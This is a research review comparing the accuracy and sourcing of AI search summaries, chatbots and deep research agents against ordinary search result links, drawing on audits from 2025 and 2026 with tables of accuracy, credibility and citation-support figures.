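Suppose 60% of search results give the right answer, and 85% of the results that give any answer are correct. Then about 11% are wrong and 29% give no answer. If the searcher tossed a coin whenever a result gave no answer, the score would rise from 60% to about 75%, not far below the models' scores.

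Fernández-Pichel and colleagues simulated two kinds of reader, which was a better solution than tossing a coin. The "lazy" reader goes down the search results and believes the first page that gives a clear yes or no. The "diligent" reader continues until three pages have given an answer and goes with the majority. The lazy reader looked at about two results on average and the diligent one at about five, but the extra effort did not reduce wrong decisions. Both readers still did worse than the language models, so the scoring alone does not explain the models' advantage.

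The search engines also did very badly on the few questions that every model got wrong. On average, 60% of the top ten results were correct for the 2022 questions, but only 4% were correct for the questions that every model got wrong. A person who doubted a model's answer to one of these questions and checked it on Google would probably have found the same mistake there.

These models are old, and none of them searched the web in the main test, so they were not AI research assistants in the sense used here. A further experiment came closer by giving five of the models passages from Google's top results along with the question. On the 2021 questions, the weakest of the five went from 36% correct to over 70% with one type of prompt. Several models did slightly worse on the COVID-19 questions, which they already answered well. Accuracy depended most on the quality of the passages. The models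 hardly ever failed when all three passages in a prompt were correct, but their accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong. An assistant that searches the web can therefore repeat errors from the search results it reads, even when it would have answered correctly without searching.

Unlike real people, the simulated readers believe whatever they read. Tests like these can estimate every tool's exposure rate under the same conditions, but only experiments with human participants can measure the false beliefs that result.

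### Wrong answers and missing answers

In the largest recent test of this design, *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026), Liu, Feng and colleagues took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from search logs, more than half of them about health. Between January and March 2026, they collected links and AI summaries from Baidu, Sogou and the Chinese version of Bing. They also tested three language models without web access. They used the lazy reader from the health study for the links.

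A tool can give a right answer, a wrong answer or no clear answer. The first two columns below are percentages that Liu and colleagues report, and the last is 100 minus their sum.

| Tool | Right | No clear answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, links | 71.8% | 4.5% | 23.7% |
| Baidu, AI summary | 58.4% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Bing, links | 68.7% | 7.8% | 23.5% |
| Bing, AI summary | 61.3% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
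| Sogou, links | 61.6% | 16.8% | 21.6% |
| Sogou, AI summary | 56.3% | 24.1% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.3% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 47.9% | 34.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen-Max | 33.7% | 57.3% | 9.0% |

On all three search engines, links led to the right answer more often than AI summaries did, by 5 to 13 percentage points, but the summaries led to slightly fewer wrong answers. Qwen-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the fewest right answers and the fewest wrong ones, because it gave no definite answer to more than half of the questions. The last column is the relevant one for comparing how much misinformation each tool spreads, although a tool that rarely answers is not very useful.

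The differences in that column are too small to rank links and summaries with confidence. An AI system derived the "correct" answers from web passages, and other AI systems graded what the tools returned. People who checked a sample of those grades agreed with 86% of them for AI summaries and 80% for links. Errors of that size could easily outweigh a gap of two or three points, and they may also explain part of the roughly 20% of answers that appear wrong. Sogou's figures have another weakness because Sogou showed no usable summary for about 30% of the questions.

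The tools differed more on questions whose correct answer was "no". These questions are the most like checking a false claim, and every tool did worse on them. The lazy reader of search results got more than 88% of the "yes" questions right but only 32% to 45% of the "no" questions. AI summaries stayed below 60% on the "no" questions, but Liu and colleagues describe the summaries as closer to the language models than to the search engines. Reading three results instead of one hardly helped the searcher.

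Web pages that support a claim are generally easier to find than pages that dispute it, which may be why the links did so badly. A lazy reader who asks whether some food cures a disease will often reach a page that recommends it before one that says it doesn't work. Language models also tend to give answers that agree with whatever the question assumes. The correct answer to 69% of the questions was "yes", so a tool that always said "yes" would have scored only 4 to 10 points below the 73% to 79% that these tools achieved when they gave a clear answer.

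Not every comparison favours AI on false claims or health. *The Reliability Gap*, the rosacea study, rated search engine information above chatbot information, though only for overall quality. In the tests that come closest to counting falsehoods, chatbots did better than search results pages on foreign propaganda, and AI summaries did about as well as links on everyday Chinese questions. How well AI summaries did on propaganda depended mostly on who provided them.

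<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: S5, the Michigan Public copy of NPR's article, is not used here. The researcher's note says the tool barred the npr.org original and said not to look for it elsewhere, and asks you to confirm that the copy may be used; no confirmation came with the pages. The NPR test is told from S2 and your brief. Left out as a result: the names of all six chatbots and of the fourth search engine, the detailed coding questions and the rules for link relevance. These can be added if you confirm. -->

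## The sources AI summaries cite and the links search engines rank

The health tests showed that the accuracy of an AI answer depends heavily on the pages behind it. An AI research assistant could therefore spread more or less misinformation than a search results page, depending on which has the better sources. Several teams have compared the two sets of sources, mostly on Google, and disagree about which is more credible.

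### How often AI summaries appear

The sources an AI summary cites matter only when Google shows the summary. Estimates of how often Google shows one range from 8% to 97%, mainly because researchers used very different queries.

Pew Research Center (2025) measured searches by real users in the United States. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, sent roughly 12,000 English queries to Google in autumn 2024 and again between August and November 2025. Most came from public collections of questions people had typed into Google, Bing or Quora. The first round covered the seven countries that then had AI Overviews, and by the last round the study covered 243. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, used 11,500 queries, including a representative sample of 5,000 real searches, and added separate sets on politicians and trending topics. Li, Guan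 and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, searched from Milan with queries from Bing's logs.

| Queries | Date | Share with an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own searches (Pew Research Center) | March 2025 | 18% |
| Benchmark queries, searched from the US (Aral and colleagues) | 2024, then 2025 | 42%, then 67% |
| Representative real searches (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 51.5% |
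| Trending topics (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| "What is the politician [name] known for?" (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 93.8% |
| Trending topics (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| English queries from Bing's logs (Li and colleagues) | June–July 2026 | 97.0% |

Summaries have clearly become more common, because Aral and colleagues repeated identical queries. The other rows don't form a trend.

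The form of a query strongly affects whether an AI summary appears. In the 2025 data from Aral and colleagues, summaries appeared for 60% of questions, 37% of statements and 12% of searches for a particular website. Grossman and colleagues got a summary for 17.4% of product searches such as "star lamp projector galaxy", but for 92% of questions about the same products. People who want to find something out are therefore much more likely to see a summary than the average searcher.

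Google seems to limit AI summaries for breaking news. Grossman and colleagues got summaries for 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% of older ones. This may spare people some errors, since fact-checkers have not yet reached new stories. But on the day Artemis II launched, Xu and colleagues got a summary for 32.1% of their trending queries, more than twice their average.

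Almost every question about what a politician was known for produced a summary, but only 7.5% of trending political queries did. This may be because the first kind of question has a settled, encyclopedic answer, which trending queries often lack. ADM+S describes a study in which Google most often withheld summaries for political figures and sensitive political topics, without telling users why.

Google's policy on a topic can also change quickly. Summaries appeared for 1% of COVID-19 queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and half of those summaries cited no source. Aral and colleagues link the increase to an executive order President Trump signed in January 2025. However, their measurements were at least nine months apart, and summaries became more common on every topic over that period.

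### Different pages for the same query

AI summaries and ranked links usually lead to different pages. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's links, its AI Overviews and Gemini on 7,439 queries for which all three returned sources. On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the links or the AI Overview for a query appeared in both. Each list had about nine pages, so the two shared roughly three. The overlap was 16% between Gemini and the links and only 11% between Gemini and AI Overviews, even though a version of Gemini writes the overviews.

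Chance accounts for some of the difference. Two simultaneous runs of the same query shared 66% of their AI Overview sources and 78% of their ordinary links. The sources change much more over longer periods. When Xu and colleagues got summaries for the same trending query on different days, the sources overlapped by about 16% on average. Someone who repeats a search the next day may not find the page a summary relied on.

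Low overlap doesn't show that either list is worse. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google's links with Bing's, using a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top of each list and equals 1 when the lists are identical. Google's links scored 0.14 against Bing's and 0.23 against the sources in AI Overviews. By this measure, switching from Google to Bing changes what people see more than switching from Google's links to the AI Overview's sources.

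Many of the extra sources come from far down Google's rankings, where few people would have found them by scrolling. In the Xu data, about half of the domains in an average AI Overview were missing from the first ten links. An audit by Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of cited websites were outside the top ten, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search*. TechSpot's *Researchers find AI search pulls from the internet's fringes* adds that 40% were outside the top 100.

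AI summaries and search links look more alike when researchers add up their sources over thousands of queries. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, through several systems. The 100 domains that AI Overviews cited most overlapped by 68% with the 100 most common in Google's links. Both draw heavily on the same large sites, but they choose different pages from them or use them for different questions.

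AI search products differ in the sources they cite. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model with web search, used a much more distinct pool that overlapped only about 25% with Google's links. Encyclopedias and reference works made up 27.3% of its citations, compared with around 10% for both Google products. Social media made up 0.1%, compared with 8.5% for AI Overviews and 13.4% for the links.

Three studies differ on whether AI summaries cite government pages more or less often than standard search results do. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were both significantly less likely to cite government and educational sites than Google's links were for the same query. Huang and colleagues found similar shares of government and institutional sources, roughly 7% to 9%, for all three systems they compared. Pew Research Center found that government sites made up 6% of the sources in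 AI summaries but only 2% of standard results. One likely reason for Pew's result is that summaries appear mostly on informational searches, where government pages are useful, while standard results also appear on shopping and entertainment searches. If so, the same-query comparison by Grossman and colleagues better shows what changes when someone reads the summary instead of the links.

Different sources can still produce similar answers. Li and colleagues asked Google the same questions in English and Chinese, and only 3.4% of the websites cited in either language appeared in both. The answers were still fairly close in meaning, though summaries that agree can both be wrong.

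### Whether the cited sites are more credible

Most audits rate whole websites rather than individual pages. Media Bias/Fact Check sorts news sites into high, medium and low credibility based on failed fact-checks, sourcing, transparency and one-sidedness. Aral and colleagues used those classes but merged medium with low. They found that AI Overviews cited significantly more of these lower-rated sites, and significantly fewer highly rated ones, than appeared in the ordinary search results.

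Aral and colleagues show the size of the difference only in a chart. Their ratings also covered just 18.7% of the domains in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. At that rate, a summary that cites eight sites would have ratings for one or two of them. The ratings come from a database of news sources, which covers few hospitals, universities or shops, although these sites are very important to the accuracy of many answers.

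Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings for their questions about politicians, and about half of the sources had a rating. Medium- and low-credibility sites made up 10.6% of rated sources in Google's links, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Grossman and colleagues don't give a significance test for the difference between links and AI Overviews. Low-credibility sites alone made up only 0.2% of sources in the links, 0.5% in AI Overviews and 0.6% in Gemini.

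Gemini may have done worse because it couldn't draw on some popular publishers. Grossman and colleagues found 21, including *The New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that appeared in both Google's links and AI Overviews but never in Gemini's citations. All 21 block the crawler that Google uses to collect material for Gemini. On questions about politicians, Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, appeared more in Gemini's citations than in Google's links. Publishers that keep their work out of AI products may thus be leading those products to use weaker sources.

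In a larger audit, AI search tools did not outperform traditional search engines on credibility. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries gathered in July and August 2025. Of all the domains in the results, 37% appeared only in the AI tools' answers.

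Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited higher-rated sources, on average, than the search pages they appeared on. They scored the sources for their trending queries with PC1, which combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings into one number between 0 and 1. Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the same first pages of results. AI Overviews had the higher average in all 19 topic categories, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

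Looking beyond the first page of results also did not lower the quality of Google's sources. Sources from the 29.8% of domains absent from that page scored slightly higher for quality than the rest (0.757 against 0.724).

Much of the AI advantage comes from citing social media less often. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit supplied 49.9% of the first-page links but 14.2% of the AI Overviews' sources. Xu and colleagues saved every link on the page, an average of about 32 per query, and most people look at far fewer. The advantage disappears when the comparison includes only the links near the top.

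| Links compared | Average score, AI Overview sources | Average score, search links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The AI figures vary slightly because each row includes only queries with at least one scored source on each side. Apart from the last row, the differences are small. The largest of these, 0.037 for the first link, is about a quarter of the gap between the scores of Reuters and *The New York Times*, so it is weak evidence of how many false claims a reader would see.

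A score for a whole site can also be badly wrong for a single page, as with the European Parliament's page on chemtrails. A hospital's video on YouTube would get the same score as every conspiracy channel there. PC1 gives a few sections of websites their own scores, though. Facebook's news section gets 0.833, about twice the score of Facebook as a whole.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *SourceBench* by scoring the pages themselves. They put 100 queries to 12 systems and used a language model to rate 3,996 pages from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including factual accuracy, objectivity and the author's accountability. GPT-5's sources ranked first overall, and those of Perplexity's Sonar Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the bottom three. Google's top five links ranked in the middle half. The study used only 100 queries and models that have since been replaced, so the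 exact order matters less than the finding that some AI tools chose better pages than Google's top links and others chose worse ones.

### Why the audits disagree

Xu and colleagues suggest that Aral and colleagues got a different result because they used broad rating classes, which can group a rigorous newspaper with a partisan outlet. A continuous score such as PC1 separates the two. Xu and colleagues partly tested this explanation by scoring their own results with a coarse measure from Media Bias/Fact Check. AI Overviews still scored higher, by 0.106, compared with 0.133 under PC1 for the same links, so broad classes alone don't reverse the result. Aral and colleagues also merged the medium and low classes, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether that made a difference.

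Which sites are scored seems to matter more than how fine-grained the scores are. Xu and colleagues also tried a list of ratings by Lasser and colleagues. When they kept only sites on both that list and PC1's, the PC1 gap shrank to 0.008. The average score of the first-page links rose to 0.827, probably because the Lasser list leaves out the large social platforms. A third measure, which estimates a news site's reliability from its hyperlinks to other sites, showed no significant difference between AI Overviews and links.

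They also varied how many links down the page they counted, with the results in the table above. Grossman and colleagues compared AI Overviews with fewer than nine links per query, while the headline figure from Xu and colleagues was based on about 32. Counting only the first ten links removes more than two thirds of the AI advantage, and counting only the first five removes all of it. This brings the audits much closer but doesn't fully reconcile them, because AI Overviews kept a small lead over the first ten links.

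No audit has isolated the effect of trending queries. They could plausibly favour AI Overviews, because results pages about the day's news and sport are full of social media posts that a summary can leave out. Huang and colleagues used mostly encyclopedic queries, for which only 13.4% of Google's links were to social media, so leaving it out would have given a summary less of an advantage. The large share of sport queries in the Xu data can't fully explain AI Overviews' lead there, since they also led on science, health and politics. Zhang and colleagues built most of their queries from trending topics and found no advantage for AI, but they tested chatbots and Google's AI Mode instead of AI Overviews.

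Google may also have improved its choice of sources between late 2025 and spring 2026, but this is untested, and showing it would require running the same queries again and scoring them in the same way. Later results have not always favoured AI. In September 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that pages cited in AI Overviews on health questions scored lower than the top five links on four of six quality criteria. Location could also explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues searched only from Virginia, while Aral and colleagues sent English queries from all over the world.

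On current evidence, AI Overviews cite better sites than the average link on a first page with many results, and sites about as good as the first few links. The summary therefore offers no clear gain in source quality to people who usually click near the top, but it probably helps those who would otherwise have scrolled down to a Facebook post.

### How a summary can misstate a credible source

An AI tool can choose a good page and still misreport its contents, and a score for the source's credibility would not reveal the error. Aral and colleagues recount an early case from the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, in which a Google AI answer said that studies had linked abortion to much higher risks of infection and haemorrhage. The study it referred to had found those risks in women who decided against an abortion.

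A summary can also take its answer from the one bad source among several good ones, a problem that an average score for the sources would hide. Hours before Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua boxed in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won. The AI Overview named Paul and cited several sources, but the only one supporting that answer was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

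Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. These claims were spread across many of the summaries. Only 41.9% of the summaries had support for every claim, and 2.7% had support for fewer than half.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower. The researchers did not read social media posts or videos, so a claim from a YouTube clip would have counted as unsupported. If the posts and videos cited in a summary contained all of its unsupported claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims about weather forecasts and school closures were also wrongly counted as unsupported because the cited pages had changed before the researchers saved them. The checking itself seems sound, since the language model that did it agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

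Xu and colleagues describe the credibility of sources and the support for claims as largely independent. Science had the most credible sources of any topic, but health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8% compared with 91.8% for science. If most unsupported claims arise when the AI writes the summary, restricting Google to reputable sites would not remove them.

A summary's citations can also give a false impression of what it relies on. Huang and colleagues broke summaries into single statements and estimated how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, forum and social media posts scored 22 percentage points below the average cited source, pages with a negative tone scored 14 points below it, and Wikipedia scored 5 points above it. Debunks are often negative, so summaries might leave out corrections, but Huang and colleagues did not look at debunks separately.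 Their method favours long pages, which probably exaggerates the gap for short posts.

Huang and colleagues suspect that AI summaries also sound more certain than their sources, but they did not compare hedging in the two. If they are right, a summary could cite a careful article about a preliminary finding and present the finding as settled. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched the web, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. The first two figures are more informative to compare because they come from the same model. Some of the drop between them may be justified, since an answer based on retrieved sources may need less hedging.

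## Accuracy of AI answers and support in their cited pages

An AI answer can be true even if the page it cites doesn't support it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written investment reports, describes a claim that correctly put the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys, another software company, at $35 billion. The cited link did not work, and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of the page. An answer can also be false even if the cited page supports it, as with the AI Overview that took a made-up result for Jake Paul's fight from a satirical Facebook post.

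Some answers are both inaccurate and unsupported by the pages they cite. Another claim in the investment reports was that the British competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the date on the cited government page was 3 November.

Most audits of AI answers measure whether the cited page supports the answer, because that is easier to check than whether the answer is true. Checking support requires only the answer and the cited page, while checking truth requires finding the right answer.

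### Checking an answer claim by claim

Auditors usually begin by splitting an answer into single claims, because a sentence can be partly true and partly false. For example, "Artemis II launched in April 2026 and orbited the Moon" contains one true claim and one false one. The auditors then set aside sentences that make no factual claim, fetch the text of each cited page and use a language model to judge whether that text supports the claim. People check a sample of the model's judgments.

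The more careful procedures check whether the cited page supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. In *CompareDR* (2026), the checking model judges support for every claim using only the cited page, and judges truth using any evidence it has. A page that supports only part of a claim counts as partial support, and a page that won't load doesn't count as contradicting the claim.

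*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) records the verdicts in two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marks the sources each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that support it. The paper's worked example has five sources and seven statements, six of them relevant to the question. One of the six has no supporting source, so the unsupported share is one in six. The answer contains seven citations, but only four lead to a page that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. Citation accuracy gives the worse result here because a statement can cite the wrong page even when another listed page supports it.

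The results depend heavily on how auditors define and count support. Some accept support from any listed source, while others accept it only from the page cited for the claim. Auditors also differ in whether they report the share of claims with support or the share of answers in which every claim has support. The second measure tends to be lower for longer answers. If 90% of claims have support and the unsupported ones are distributed at random, about 73% of answers with three claims will be fully supported, compared with about 25% of answers with 13 claims.

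### The Oumi analysis of AI Overviews

The AI start-up Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times*, which published the results in April 2026. The audit covered 4,326 Google searches in two rounds, one in October 2025, when a Gemini 2 model wrote the summaries, and one in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose between the rounds but support from the cited pages fell.

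| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers without full support | 37% | 56% |
| All summaries that were both correct and fully supported | About 54% | 39% |

The 54% is a calculation from the two figures above it, and the 39% is Oumi's own figure.

A program ran each search, took a screenshot of the summary and converted it to text. GPT-5 then compared the summary with the known answer, and HallOumi++, Oumi's checking model, judged whether the cited sources supported each claim. GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question. If the question was about a birth date, a summary with the right date and the wrong birthplace would have counted as correct, so the 91% doesn't measure the accuracy of everything in the summaries.

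Sources supported only 67% of the claims, much lower than the 89% implied by Xu and colleagues' finding that 11% were unsupported. One likely reason is that Oumi gave its checker only the passage that Google's link pointed to, along with the page's title and address. A claim confirmed only elsewhere on the page would have counted as unsupported. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text on the page, or sources that Google didn't list.

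Google sometimes found a good source but still gave a wrong answer. When asked about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it found the right website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. When asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism site but named the Neuse instead of the Little River. Problems with the sources contributed to another error, in which a summary drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information and gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened.

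Oumi suggests that newer "thinking" models may hallucinate more, which could explain why a model's answers became less well supported even as they became more accurate. Another possibility is that Gemini 3 learned more facts in training and adds correct ones that its cited passages don't contain. That would fit work by van Dort and Heuss, described in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). They found that, inside a model that answers from retrieved text, the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

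Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, its checker. Oumi's published hand check of HallOumi is also small. On 25 accurate summaries, HallOumi wrongly passed nothing and wrongly failed about 3%. Errors of that size could not produce a 19-point rise in unsupported answers unless HallOumi was much worse at judging Gemini 3's answers than Gemini 2's.

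### Google's objections to the questions

The questions came from SimpleQA, a test built at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Paid trainers wrote short questions, each with one answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. A second trainer then answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the test only if the two trainers' answers agreed.

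A Google spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers *SimpleQA Verified*, a shorter version for which Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the original to 1,000 questions. They removed ambiguous questions, corrected wrong answers and reduced repetition in the original, which had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

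The test does contain mistakes, as critics object, but they have little effect on scores. Wei and colleagues themselves estimated that about 3% of the questions had a problem. When Haas and colleagues reconciled conflicting sources and allowed a range for numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without search rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. It fell to 55.6% when they kept only the hardest 1,000 questions. In its reply to Google, Oumi said that Gemini models' scores on the original and revised versions differ by no more than about three points.

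Google's objection that the test doesn't reflect what people search for is stronger. SimpleQA consists of questions about obscure facts that AI models had already answered incorrectly, so AI Overviews probably answer more than 91% of ordinary factual questions correctly. It has no questions about symptoms, rumours or politics that require judgement, and accuracy on those could be higher or lower. Neither objection explains the change between the two rounds, which used the same questions.

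The 9% error rate is also a poor basis for the very large totals that appeared in the press, because there is no reason to think that Google gets everyday searches wrong as often as it gets SimpleQA wrong. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) applied the rate to half of Google's five trillion yearly searches and got 225 billion false summaries a year. It is reasonable to assume that half of searches produce a summary, since Grossman and colleagues found that 51.5% did.

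Models answer these questions more accurately when they can search the web. GPT-4o got 38.2% of them right in 2024 without searching. Chandler reports that Gemini 3 gave wrong information for 28% of queries in Google's own tests and did better when combined with Google's search engine.

### Health answers that physicians had prepared for

In the fullest audit of both accuracy and support, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google on 16–18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote a rubric for every question, listing what a good answer should include and avoid. For example, an answer loses eight points for advising someone who missed a dose of the blood thinner warfarin to take a double dose.

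Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions. The overviews cited 44.4% of the pages among the top five links. They drew more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. The pages they cited were less likely to name a qualified author or belong to a recognised medical or public institution (59% against 64%) and to disclose funding or other interests (32% against 35%). These gaps are small, and they measure transparency rather than the accuracy of the advice.

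The cited pages were much better as sources than as support for what the overviews said. The overviews contained 24,060 statements, and the researchers could check about half of them against a cited page. Their checker, a public version of HallOumi, found support for 47.1% of those. It was stricter than human reviewers, and after correcting for its errors the researchers estimated 56.7%, with a range of about 45% to 69%. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

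About one in eleven overviews cited no sources. The share was higher for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), but the gap was much smaller among short, single questions (7.5% versus 4.3%).

GPT-4.1 graded each overview against its rubric. On average, the overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, but this low score exaggerates how often they were wrong. They scored 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions. The rubrics were written for chatbots, whose answers tend to be longer. When the rubric included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed.

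The results for specific dangers are more worrying. For 2,065 of the answered questions, physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews (about 460, or 13% of all those graded) made such a claim. In one rubric, the claim to avoid was a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Of the overviews that had passed the general check, 28% still made a claim that the physicians had warned against. However, overviews sent people to medical care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of the emergency questions.

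Accuracy and completeness had no relationship with support. The correlation was 0.01, with a faint relationship of 0.06 among short, single questions. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the cited pages may be out of date or out of line with medical consensus, that Gemini may answer mostly from its training, or that it may write the answer first and find citations afterwards. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The result also depends on how the rubrics award points. An overview that leaves out a key warning loses points even if the cited pages support every sentence in it, so scores that largely reflect omissions would not be expected to follow support closely.

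HealthBench questions are unlike most Google searches. They average 44 words, and some were originally conversations of several turns, which the researchers joined into one query. For shorter, single questions alone, the checker's support rate was 49.9%, close to the figure for the full set.

Agnoli and colleagues graded only the overviews against the rubrics, not the top five links. Those links may also contain harmful advice, and a person who read one of them might miss even more of the information the physicians wanted. The audit shows that AI Overviews give some dangerous health advice, but it doesn't show that people would get less of it from the links underneath.

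### The Tow Center test and what came after it

An older test, from February 2025, still shapes the reputation of AI search. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, reported that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages.

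The Tow Center used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so Google's success rate was 100% by design. The test shows that the AI tools of early 2025 often failed at something a search engine does easily, usually without indicating the failure. It didn't measure how often they gave false answers to ordinary questions. Several publishers in the sample had also blocked the tools' crawlers.

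Later researchers have measured invented links on a larger scale. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited addresses worked and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as invented, though a few may have been real pages that nobody archived. Across ten systems, 3% to 13% of addresses were probably invented. In a separate test of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.2% of 168,021 addresses failed to open. When the researchers let those three models test links before finishing an answer, the share fell below 1%. Developers can thus largely fix invented links, but a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

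Citations that don't support the answer have been a more persistent problem than inaccurate answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises 2025 work by Wu and colleagues, which found that cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search.

Newer chatbots also search more, which usually makes them more accurate. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model grade the replies out of 5. When a model chose to search, they also collected its reply to the same prompt with search turned off.

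| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Factuality with search | Factuality without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Search improved factuality for three of the models and slightly lowered it for Claude. The grades are rough, because human graders came within one point of the model's grade only 67% to 77% of the time.

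Amani and colleagues also traced claims back to the pages that the chatbots had retrieved. Most claims were supported by those pages, but some were supported only by pages that the chatbot had read and not cited. An auditor who checked only the citations would call those claims unsupported, even though the chatbot hadn't made them up. Claims with no support in any retrieved page were often wrong. In the health audit, by contrast, support and accuracy were unrelated, but that audit graded whole answers, which lost most of their points through omissions, while Amani and colleagues graded individual claims.

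### Deep research agents

A deep research agent reads far more pages than a chatbot, but it also writes far more sentences, each of which could be wrong. An August 2025 audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared five such agents on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were about public debates, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and experts in various fields supplied the rest. A statement counted as unsupported only if none of the listed sources supported it.

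| Agent | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The products differ enormously, and some of the figures look doubtful. Perplexity's average report had about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations led to a page that supported the statement. The paper also reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, which is possible only if the checker had classed nearly all the supported statements as irrelevant. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text. The checker also couldn't read about 15% of the pages, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

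Comparing GPT-5's two modes is more informative, because the same company's model answered the same questions in both. With ordinary web search, 58.9% of its relevant statements lacked support, compared with 12.5% in deep research mode. Longer research can therefore improve support a great deal, although it doesn't in every product. It improved balance less, and GPT-5 deep research still gave only one side in 54.7% of its answers to the debate questions, many of which were leading questions.

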